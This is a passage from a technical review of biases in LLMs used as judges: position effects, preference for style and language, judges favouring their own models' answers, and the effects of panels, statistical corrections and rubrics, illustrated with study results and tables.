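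The size of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from balance on MT-Bench. On SummEval's summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs, split 68 to 38 between the two slots, with the rest following neither pattern.

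Small models can be less consistent than random guessing, which would give inconsistent verdicts half the time when two answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

By contrast, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in current models and suggests that better training removed it. Five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, had bias scores of at most 0.04, where 1 means always choosing the first slot. But the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge only had to notice that the two texts matched, which the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 could already do. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how position affects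 judgments of answers that differ.

### Three ways to use the order

Developers can randomize the order, judge both orders and average the results, or count a win only when both orders agree. With the gap of 0.2 and the bonus of 0.5, and assuming that the judge's two verdicts are independent, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Calls per pair | A's average score | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
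| A always first | 1 | 66.8% | None |
| Random order | 1 | 54.7% | None |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 54.7% | Depends on what is averaged |
| Win only if both agree | 2 | 54.7%, with a tie as half a win | 52.5% |

Randomizing which answer comes first requires no extra judge calls and removes nearly all the bias from the average, but each verdict is as biased as before. It therefore works well for ranking systems over many prompts but poorly for deciding a single pair. Chance can also put one system first too often, which developers can avoid by putting each system first on exactly half the prompts. For a fixed number of calls, this usually ranks systems at least as precisely as judging half as many prompts in both orders, because judging a new prompt tends to add more information than judging the same one again.

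The main mistake is leaving the order of the answers unbalanced. When Cai and colleagues kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons, rankings that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human votes.

Judging both orders allows a correction for each pair. Suppose a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Taking a verdict from each order gives each answer one win, so they tie. Wang and colleagues also combined the probabilities before taking a verdict, which here would give A 60% and the win. A developer may not want to trust a preference that changes so much with the order. Li, Peng and Xu (2026), in *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging*, shrink the log-odds as the spread between orders grows, which would cut the 60% to about 54%.

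The agreement rule is the strictest method. Under the model, the bonus cancels completely among the pairs that still have a winner, because it raises A's odds in one order by the same factor as it lowers them in the other. A wins 60% of those pairs. However, more than half the comparisons end without a winner, and a more biased judge produces more ties. Such a tie means that the judge chose different answers in the two orders, which is weak evidence that the answers are equally good.

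Letting the judge declare a tie isn't a reliable substitute. In the Guardian study, adding an "Equal" option to the overall-quality question raised the share of pairs with different verdicts in the two orders in six of eight settings. With GPT-5 mini and the article first, that share rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. Complete reversals became rarer, but on 26.4% of pairs the judge chose "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its share rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so the presence of the option changed its other choices.

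### What swapping leaves behind

Cai and colleagues prove that, in this model, averaging the two win rates never changes the favourite but always moves its win rate towards 50%. The shift is tiny when the bonus is small, as in the example, and grows with the bonus. This matters when the bonus differs between the systems being ranked. Suppose two equally good systems each have a gap of 1 over a fixed baseline, which should give both a 73% win rate. If the judge's bonus is 0.5 in one system's comparisons and 2 in the other's, their averaged win rates are 72% and 61%. Averaging the log-odds instead of the win rates recovers the gap of 1 for both, but requires token probabilities or many verdicts in each order.

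Averaging over both orders can't correct a position bonus that depends on which system comes first. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the judge adds 0.8 to A's score when A comes first and only 0.2 to B's when B does. A then wins 69% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, for an average of 57%. The results would be exactly the same if A were better by 0.3 and the judge added 0.5 to whichever answer came first, so verdicts in both orders can't distinguish the two explanations. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the general point that swapping the order reveals a judge's overall position effect, but the comparisons alone can't separate a bias for particular items from those items' quality.

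Instead of judging every pair twice, an evaluator can estimate the bonus and subtract it. Cai and colleagues show that this can work even if each pair appears in only one order. If the judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A, the three gaps between the systems add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to three times the bonus. The method fails when every system faces only a fixed baseline that always comes second, because a weak baseline and a first-slot bonus then have the same effect on the results. The systems are still ranked correctly relative to one another if the bonus is constant.

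A constant bonus is a reasonable approximation. When Cai and colleagues simulated bonuses that varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.97 to 0.93.

### Whether a rubric reduces the bias

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a rubric-based judge whose results barely changed when the order of the answers was reversed. On one benchmark, reversing the order changed the score of RRM-7B, a judge without a rubric, from 75.8 to 29.6. But the rubric-based judge was also trained with the answers in randomized order, which could by itself explain its stability.

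In the Guardian study, Zarei and colleagues ran a controlled test of something close to a rubric. They replaced the single question about overall quality with separate comparisons on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Under forced choice, this change made the order matter more in seven of eight settings. For GPT-4o mini with the article first, disagreement between the orders rose from 28.0% to 73.8%.

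The criteria helped only when the judge also wrote an analysis of the summaries on each criterion before choosing and could answer "Equal". With these two changes, disagreement was 44 to 65% lower than with criteria alone, and in seven of eight settings it was lower than under a plain forced choice on overall quality. Much of this stability came from ties. The judges called 51 to 67% of the pairs equal in both orders and named a consistent winner in only 9 to 29%, compared with 47 to 76% under the plain forced choice.

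The remaining disagreement was concentrated on the criteria where the summaries probably differed most. In the median setting, verdicts differed between the two orders on 4.0% of pairs for fluency and 42.7% for informativeness. The judges mostly answered "Equal" on fluency, while informativeness required them to weigh the facts each summary kept against those it left out. The study had no human verdicts, so it can't show whether the more consistent judgments were also more accurate.

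## Preferences for style and for the judge's own writing

Swapping the order of two answers balances the effect of position, but it can't remove a preference for something in the answers themselves. A judge that favours confident wording will favour the confident answer in either position. Like the advantage of being shown first, this preference matters most when the two answers are close in quality. Almost any other difference between them can then decide the verdict, including whether the judge's own model wrote one of them.

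Absolute ratings can hide a preference for style that pairwise comparison exposes. Suppose two answers are equally good, but confident wording raises a judge's unrounded score for one of them by 0.3 points. A judge with no noise that has to choose between them will always pick the confident one. If it instead rates each answer separately in whole points, the extra 0.3 changes the rounded score only about 30% of the time, and the other 70% of pairs tie. But rounding would hide a real 0.3-point improvement just as often.

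### Changing the style but not the content

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measures how often added style changes a judge's preference in each format. A model rewrote answers to add one of three features: assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (wordier, more complex language) or sycophancy (a flattering, overly agreeable tone). Four open-weight models then either compared the answers in both orders, with ties allowed, or scored each one from 1 to 7.

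One test used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules a program could check. For example, one prompt asked for a summary of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with bullet points in one of them and the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion". The original answer and the rewritten one both followed every rule, and the judges were told to assess only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie.

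In the other test, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two ordinary MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, had o3-mini rewrite the losing answer without changing its facts, and counted how often the rewritten answer then won.

| Judge | Matched pairs tied: scores | Matched pairs tied: comparison | MT-Bench flips: scores | MT-Bench flips: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
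| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, the rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of those based on scores. The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

The matched pairs give clearer evidence of error than the MT-Bench flips, because nothing the judges were supposed to assess had changed. In the MT-Bench study, nobody checked whether people would also have preferred the rewritten answers, and there was no control in which o3-mini rewrote an answer without adding a feature. Assertiveness, prolixity and sycophancy flipped almost identical shares of pairwise preferences (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which would make sense if some of the effect came from rewriting by a stronger model.

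### How much of the robustness comes from coarse scores

The scores are coarse, since they tie 85 to 93% of matched pairs. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and two different texts would almost never get exactly the same average. They probably rounded the averages, although the paper doesn't explain why so many were identical.

Coarse scores can hide good reasons to prefer an answer as well as bad ones. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 usually picked the better of two chat answers to which it had given the same score. Because coarse scores don't reflect small differences, they will look robust in an experiment where every small difference is irrelevant.

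The absolute scores did register larger differences, however. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues compared an answer that followed all three formatting rules with answers that broke one, two or three of them, then made the faulty answers more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the faulty answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of the absolute scores hardly changed. But breaking a rule stated in the prompt is a much bigger fault than most differences between two good chat replies.

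Scores can be robust to changes in style and still be wrong. The researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked of six chatbots more assertive and recalculated the rankings, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Those chatbots rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons and moved less in the one based on scores. But even before the rewriting, the scores had put GPT-4 in the bottom three, behind the much weaker Alpaca-13B, so the stability of the score-based ranking is little evidence that it is good.

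### Answers that look better than they are

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, provide a better test of whether coarseness explains the difference. They used 319 deceptive pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks polished but doesn't follow it. For these pairs, they took a probability-weighted average of the possible scores and didn't allow ties, so the absolute ratings couldn't benefit from rounding. They also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench answers, where ties were possible.

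This table shows how often each format agreed with the human label. PRePair is a hybrid method that Jeong and colleagues designed.

| Judge | Deceptive: ratings | Deceptive: comparison | Deceptive: PRePair | Ordinary: ratings | Ordinary: comparison | Ordinary: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
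| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

All four judges were more accurate with ratings than with comparisons on the deceptive pairs, but the reverse was true on the ordinary pairs. The ratings of deceptive pairs weren't rounded, so coarseness can't fully explain why the ratings were more robust. Putting two answers side by side seems to make a misleading difference more influential. The effect was 1.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

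Ties made ratings less accurate on the ordinary pairs, but comparison also did better on 358 chat pairs where Jeong and colleagues used averaged scores. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 93.9% of those pairs when comparing and 90.2% when rating. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, as its ratings were more accurate than its comparisons on both the deceptive and the ordinary pairs.

The judges often identified the fault that should have decided the verdict. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations of wrong choices in pairwise comparisons, and 64 of them correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. In those cases, the error came in the last step, when the judge weighed that fault against the answer's appealing features.

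### Analysing each answer before comparing

PRePair has the judge write a short analysis of each answer without seeing the other one. The judge then gets both answers with their analyses and picks a winner.

One prompt asked for an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer listed self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and automated trading, while the second described a single robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5 Turbo explained its reasoning with both answers in view, it chose the list for its breadth. With PRePair, it noted that the prompt had asked for one example and chose the vacuum cleaner, which matched the human label.

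On the deceptive pairs, PRePair raised pairwise accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across six judges. The gain ranged from 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o. A control shows that analyzing each answer in isolation helps beyond the effect of the extra writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 54.2% accuracy with PRePair, but only 37.6% when it wrote the same kind of separate analyses with both answers in view.

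PRePair lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and a single comparison takes three judge calls instead of one. The extra calls are easier to justify when ranking many answers, because the judge can reuse its analysis of each answer. Twenty analyses are enough for all 190 pairs of 20 answers.

### Answers in different languages

The language of an answer can also decide a comparison. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to 11,478 multiple-choice questions, available in English and 14 other languages. In the mixed pairs, one answer was in English and the other wasn't, and the prompt included an instruction to disregard language.

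The researchers measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge with accuracies of 90% and 70% would have a preference of 20 points. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied more. Aya Expanse 32B almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual use, almost always favoured the other language.

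Zhou and colleagues also tested whether judges simply prefer text they find predictable. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Lower perplexity went with a stronger preference, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. A statistical model predicted preferences better from perplexity and language together than from perplexity alone, particularly for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. Their perplexity measure was noisy, which probably makes the separate effect of language look larger than it is.

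The study didn't include absolute ratings, so it can't show whether pairwise comparison makes language bias worse. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges rating single answers also gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages, so switching to absolute ratings would not remove the problem.

### When the judge's own model wrote the better answer

A judge shows self-preference bias when it favours text from its own model more than the text's quality warrants. A high win rate for the judge's own model doesn't establish this bias, because that model may have written the better answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) criticises earlier pairwise tests for failing to separate this bias from real differences in quality.

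Separating a judge's tastes from the quality of the answers requires a standard that doesn't come from the judge. An answer key or a program can provide one for maths and code, as can people for open-ended text. Other LLM judges are a cheaper substitute, but they may share the judge's tastes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used such outside judgments and concluded that Qwen2.5-72B's high scores for its own answers may reflect their quality.

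Even with a good standard, a single average can hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. Suppose the judge's model wrote the better answer in 70% of pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 90% of those pairs and in 50% of the rest, so it picks its own answer 78% of the time. The 8-point gap between 78% and 70% combines two errors that partly cancel. The judge wrongly picks its own answer in 15% of all pairs and wrongly rejects it in 7%. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks only at the pairs where the judge's own answer was worse.

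### Other models' wrong answers as a control

A judge may vote for its own worse answer for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. If a model gets a maths question wrong, it is probably also less reliable at judging answers to that question, and it might be just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, while keeping the rival answer the same. Any extra votes for the judge's own answer are then a better measure of self-preference. On a maths benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% when it compared them with right ones, and gave other models' wrong answers about 34%. This 20-point excess comes from only 20 questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33% and other models' about 38%, so it showed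 no self-preference.

The researchers applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 pairs, 16 models and nine datasets. The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The 89.6% is an average, and individual results varied widely. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

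The control may also resolve a disagreement about model size. *Beyond the Surface* reports that larger models show less self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models tend to show more. The latter reused the former's data, including these results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval:

| Judge size (parameters) | Probability given to own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
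|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was close to guessing, whether or not it had written the worse answer. The 32-billion-parameter judge rarely preferred a worse answer, but it was about twice as likely to do so when the answer was its own. Larger judges therefore make fewer mistakes in their own favour, but authorship accounts for a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

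The control has limits. "Worse" means worse than the same rival answer, so the two inferior answers may not be equally bad. For open-ended tasks, the labels came from other LLMs. If the substitute answers resembled the judge's own style, subtracting their votes would also remove some of the preference being measured.

### Self-preference in both formats

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in both formats on the same outputs. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Open-weight judges compared two answers in both orders, rated a single answer by stating how many instructions it met, or marked each instruction separately as met or not met. The judges had the same list of instructions in every format.

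The researchers counted how often a judge treated answers that should have lost too favourably. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A judge that overrated 30% of its own answers that should have lost, and 20% of the unrelated models', would have a ratio of 1.5.

Self-preference was clearly worse when judges compared answers in pairs than when they gave absolute ratings or marked instructions separately. The last two methods gave similar results. Pombal and colleagues suggest that seeing a rival's answer makes it easier for a judge to identify its own. This is the most direct evidence that comparison increases self-preference, but it comes from one benchmark with strict formatting requirements.

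Coarse verdicts may again account for part of the advantage. When the judges marked instructions separately, 88 to 98% of the errors in favour of their own answers turned a loss into a tie rather than a win. Some judges also passed nearly everything. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of those by unrelated models. Because the rate for unrelated models was already so high, the ratio between the two couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if Gemma had passed all of its own failures.

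Self-preference can be severe even without a direct comparison. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether solutions to programming problems would pass each of a series of tests. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass on 38% of the tests that its own solutions failed, but on only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' solutions failed. GPT-5 writes good code, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to predict a pass for its own solution as for the other model's.

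Only some judges favour their own answers. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for how harshly it scores in general. Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models.

### Recognition, familiarity and repeated mistakes

One explanation is that judges recognise their own text and favour it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On the programming problems, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, the difference was too small to be clear.

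Other evidence suggests that models recognise their own writing poorly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to name which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, most models rarely said yes. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models relied mainly on a text's quality to decide whether it was theirs. If a judge claims to have written whatever it considers good, recognition will correlate with high scores without causing them.

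A second explanation for apparent self-preference is that judges prefer low-perplexity text in general, and a model's own text tends to be predictable to it. Pombal and colleagues tested this by considering only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The ratio was still 1.48 on the programming problems, but it was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. A preference for predictable text may therefore explain much of the bias on some tasks but not all.

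*Beyond the Surface* found self-preference in models that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training to follow instructions didn't make the preference stronger. This fits the familiarity account reasonably well, because the preference exists before developers train a model to behave as an assistant.

Even a judge with no preference for its own writing may favor its own answers because it repeats its mistakes. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem when it writes the code, it may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the code. This could explain why the ratio was so much higher for programs than for chat answers. It can't easily explain all the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues found, because their results were similar when the substitute had the same wrong answer as the judge.

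Both main accounts of self-preference date from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, cited by Pombal and colleagues, linked a model's preference for its own news summaries to its ability to recognise them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, cited by Zhou and colleagues, linked self-preference to perplexity. Newer controls weaken the first result in particular. Roytburg and colleagues used the same two collections of news articles and found that GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less probability than other models' inferior summaries.

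### Why hiding the author's name is not enough

Developers should still remove names. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels attributing a text to the judge or to another model can bias the judge's scores in either direction. But the judges that Pombal and colleagues tested favoured their own answers even though the prompts contained no names. The cause of this preference must therefore be in the text or in the judge's understanding of the task.

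Showing the real model names can even reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Koo and colleagues in which large models favoured their own answers less when the names were visible, while smaller models favoured theirs more.

Paraphrasing every answer would hide more of the author's style, but it would also create new differences. In the MT-Bench experiment, o3-mini's rewriting flipped about a third of pairwise preferences. Paraphrasing also can't correct a judge that repeats its own reasoning error, because the error remains in the rewritten answer.

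Asking the judge to reason before its verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference for some models but increased it for Qwen models. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in marking IFEval instructions rose from 84% to 92% with more reasoning, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

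### Mixed panels

A panel limits the influence of any one judge's preference for its own model. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five model families. On the programming problems, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.2 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.2 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, where the bias was smaller to begin with, none of the reductions was statistically clear.

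Part of the bias remains because judges share mistakes, as Kohli also found. On tests that every model's program had failed, the five judges agreed slightly more often than they would by chance, which means they wrongly passed some of the same programs.

A panel works better when it excludes the models whose answers it is judging. HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used a panel's majority vote as the standard for measuring self-preference. The self-preference ratio of gpt-oss-120b was 1.00 when it was on the panel and rose to 1.26 when they removed it and its relatives. But excluding those models means that different judges rate different answers, so a developer using absolute ratings would also need to correct for some judges being stricter than others.

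### Statistical correction

An evaluator can also compare a judge's verdicts with those of people or another judge to estimate the bonus the judge gives its own model, and then subtract that bonus. Suppose a judge prefers its own model to a rival 73% of the time, while people prefer that model 62% of the time. The gaps in strength are about 1.0 and 0.5 in log-odds, so the judge's bonus is about 0.5.

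UDA, a method presented at AAAI 2026, replaces the human verdicts with the average rating from many judges. Zhang and colleagues had ten models answer 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judge one another's answers. They measured self-preference by comparing each model's rating of itself with the other judges' average rating of it. GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher than the others did, and GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower. This measure can't show whether a model's own rating or the others' average was more accurate.

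The method adjusts the Elo update separately for each comparison. It turns the two answers, and the judge's own answer to the same prompt, into lists of numbers that represent their content and style. A small neural network uses the similarities between these lists to set the step size *K* and how much of a win each answer gets. Normally, when two models have equal ratings and *K* is 32, the winner gains 16 points. If the network detects signs of bias, it might set *K* to 20 and count the result as 0.7 of a win, so that the winner gains only 4. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average ratings of all ten judges.

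Zhang and colleagues then applied the network to 100 new prompts with human labels:

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, average for one judge | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA, average for one judge | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

UDA made a typical judge much more accurate, but averaging the ten judges' ordinary ratings worked even better. A developer who already has verdicts from all ten therefore has little reason to use UDA. It makes more sense for one who can train the network once with a full panel and then pay for only one judge. The correlations cover only ten models, so they are fairly uncertain.

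Removing the judge's own answer from the network's input brought the judges' ratings slightly closer together, but those ratings then matched people's less well than ordinary Elo ratings did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. If most of them favour long answers, the training would pass that preference on to a judge that didn't have it.

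## What a detailed rubric adds

A rubric changes what the judge looks for, while a statistical correction adjusts its verdicts afterwards. Developers often add a rubric when they switch from ratings to comparisons. If the new judge does better, they can't tell which change helped.

Separating the two effects takes four versions of the judge, all tested on the same answers. Suppose they reach these accuracies:

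| Format | General instruction | Detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | 60% | 72% |
| Pairwise comparison | 70% | 74% |

Adding the rubric alone gains 12 points, switching to comparison alone gains 10, and doing both gains 14. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains because the two changes partly fix the same errors. Someone who tried only the first and last versions might credit the 14-point gain to comparison, even though the rubric alone gains 12.

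Published studies tend to cover only two of the four combinations of format and rubric. Landesberg compared the formats without a rubric, and Pombal and colleagues compared them with one. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, added rubrics to verdicts on single answers, and Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, added them to comparisons. Comparing results across these studies can't replace an experiment that covers all four combinations, because the judges, answers and rubrics all differed.

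### The parts of a rubric

The core of a rubric is its criteria and the descriptions of each level. A checklist gives each criterion only two levels, yes and no. Some rubrics include a reference answer to show what a correct response contains. Weights set how much each criterion matters, and a combining rule combines the results into one verdict, for example by adding up points or by failing any answer that misses a single check.

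Level descriptions don't fully control the scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) attached different numbers to the same descriptions and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the original ones better than a plain rerun did, and no judge was fully immune to the change.

Using fewer levels may help less than it seems to. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, found that agreement between judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher with two levels than with three, and concluded that partial credit only adds ambiguity. But it measured agreement with macro F1, which tends to be higher when there are fewer levels. Random guessing gets about 0.50 with two equally common levels and 0.33 with three, a gap of about 17 points, which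 is almost as large as the reported one.

### One pair of answers under different rules

Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge and how to tell when one has gone off. Answer A gives the right time, one week, but doesn't describe the signs of spoilage. Answer B wrongly gives three weeks, but describes the signs and is easier to follow.

A judge making a holistic choice could pick either answer, since it decides for itself how much the error matters. If it compares the answers one criterion at a time, A wins on accuracy and B wins on completeness and clarity. With a checklist, it decides separately for each answer whether the time is right, whether the warning signs are there and whether the text is clear. Both answers are clear enough to pass the last check.

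| Method | Combining rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three comparisons | One point each | 1 | 2 | B wins |
| Three comparisons | Accuracy counts three times | 3 | 2 | A wins |
| Checklist | One point each | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Checklist | Accuracy counts three times | 4 | 2 | A wins |
| Checklist | Every check must pass | Fail | Fail | Both fail |

The judge identifies the same strengths and weaknesses in every row, and only the calculation of the score changes. The checklist also does not record B's advantage in clarity, just as a coarse rating scale hides small differences.

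### Adding a rubric to verdicts on single answers

Asgari and colleagues tested checklists on 160 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked whether each text was faithful to its sources. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the checks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied them. A text passed only if it met every check.

| Instructions | Faithful texts passed | Unfaithful texts caught | Average of the two |
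|---|---|---|---|
| General verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

A rubric with three checks did about as well as a general instruction, and one with ten did much worse. One of the ten checks forbade conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported. It rejected about half of the faithful answers to questions, because answering from several passages takes light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

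Much of the error came from requiring a text to pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good texts and their errors are independent, only 60% of good texts pass all ten. When Asgari and colleagues gave the judge the same ten checks as one paragraph and asked for an overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts.

A rubric helped more on reports about security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. With only a general instruction, Sonnet passed every correct report but also every report that had missed a finding, because the prompt included no instruction to check for completeness. Six hand-written checks caught every flawed report and passed 95.8% of the correct ones.

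### Adding a rubric to comparisons

Jayarao and colleagues had three small Qwen 3 models compare answer pairs from RewardBench in both orders, with a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark. These are the accuracies for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
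| With rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| With reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| With reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The rubric helped most on safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy about when to refuse, and a judge can't infer that policy from the two answers. It barely helped on reasoning tasks, where working through the problem first was far more useful. With the rubric, the smallest model's accuracy on safety fell from 47.8% to 44.0%, both below chance.

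Developers may see smaller gains than these in practice, because the researchers knew which subset each pair came from and could match the rubric to it. Jayarao and colleagues also tested position bias and a preference for wordy answers, but those tests compared judges with and without reasoning, so they provide no evidence about rubrics.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) points out that a benchmark with an LLM judge has to specify judging criteria as well as a metric. Changing those criteria can alter individual verdicts while barely affecting the overall score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, once with the benchmark's usual criteria and once with criteria that put accuracy first. The new criteria changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, but rerunning either version changed about 20%, so the criteria account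 for roughly 7 percentage points. The overall score moved by only half a point out of 100 because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The test doesn't show which criteria gave better verdicts.

### Agreement on specific attributes

Judges might notice the same qualities in two answers but weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 judges and 50,013 answer pairs. Each judge chose an overall winner and decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity or warmth. Pairs of judges agreed on the winner 74.0% of the time and on an attribute 88.2% of the time. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 on the winner, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

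The attribute figure covers only selected cases. Under the study's stable protocol, an attribute verdict counts only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders, and two judges are compared only where both verdicts count. The overall verdicts weren't filtered this way because the judges gave them in only one order. The table shows how much the selection matters for the 19 judges left after Cao and colleagues excluded two with severe position bias. The percentages in brackets are the share of attribute comparisons that counted.

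| Attribute verdicts used | Agreement when judges chose the same winner | Agreement when they chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice in both orders | 91.9% (30.4%) | 85.9% (22.0%) |
| First order only | 78.5% (52.9%) | 69.5% (48.0%) |

Even the single-order figures leave out cases where a judge gave no clear attribute verdict. Counting "no clear verdict" as a third option reverses the pattern, with a kappa of 0.491 for overall preferences and 0.425 for stable attribute verdicts. This means judges often disagreed about whether two answers differed on an attribute at all.

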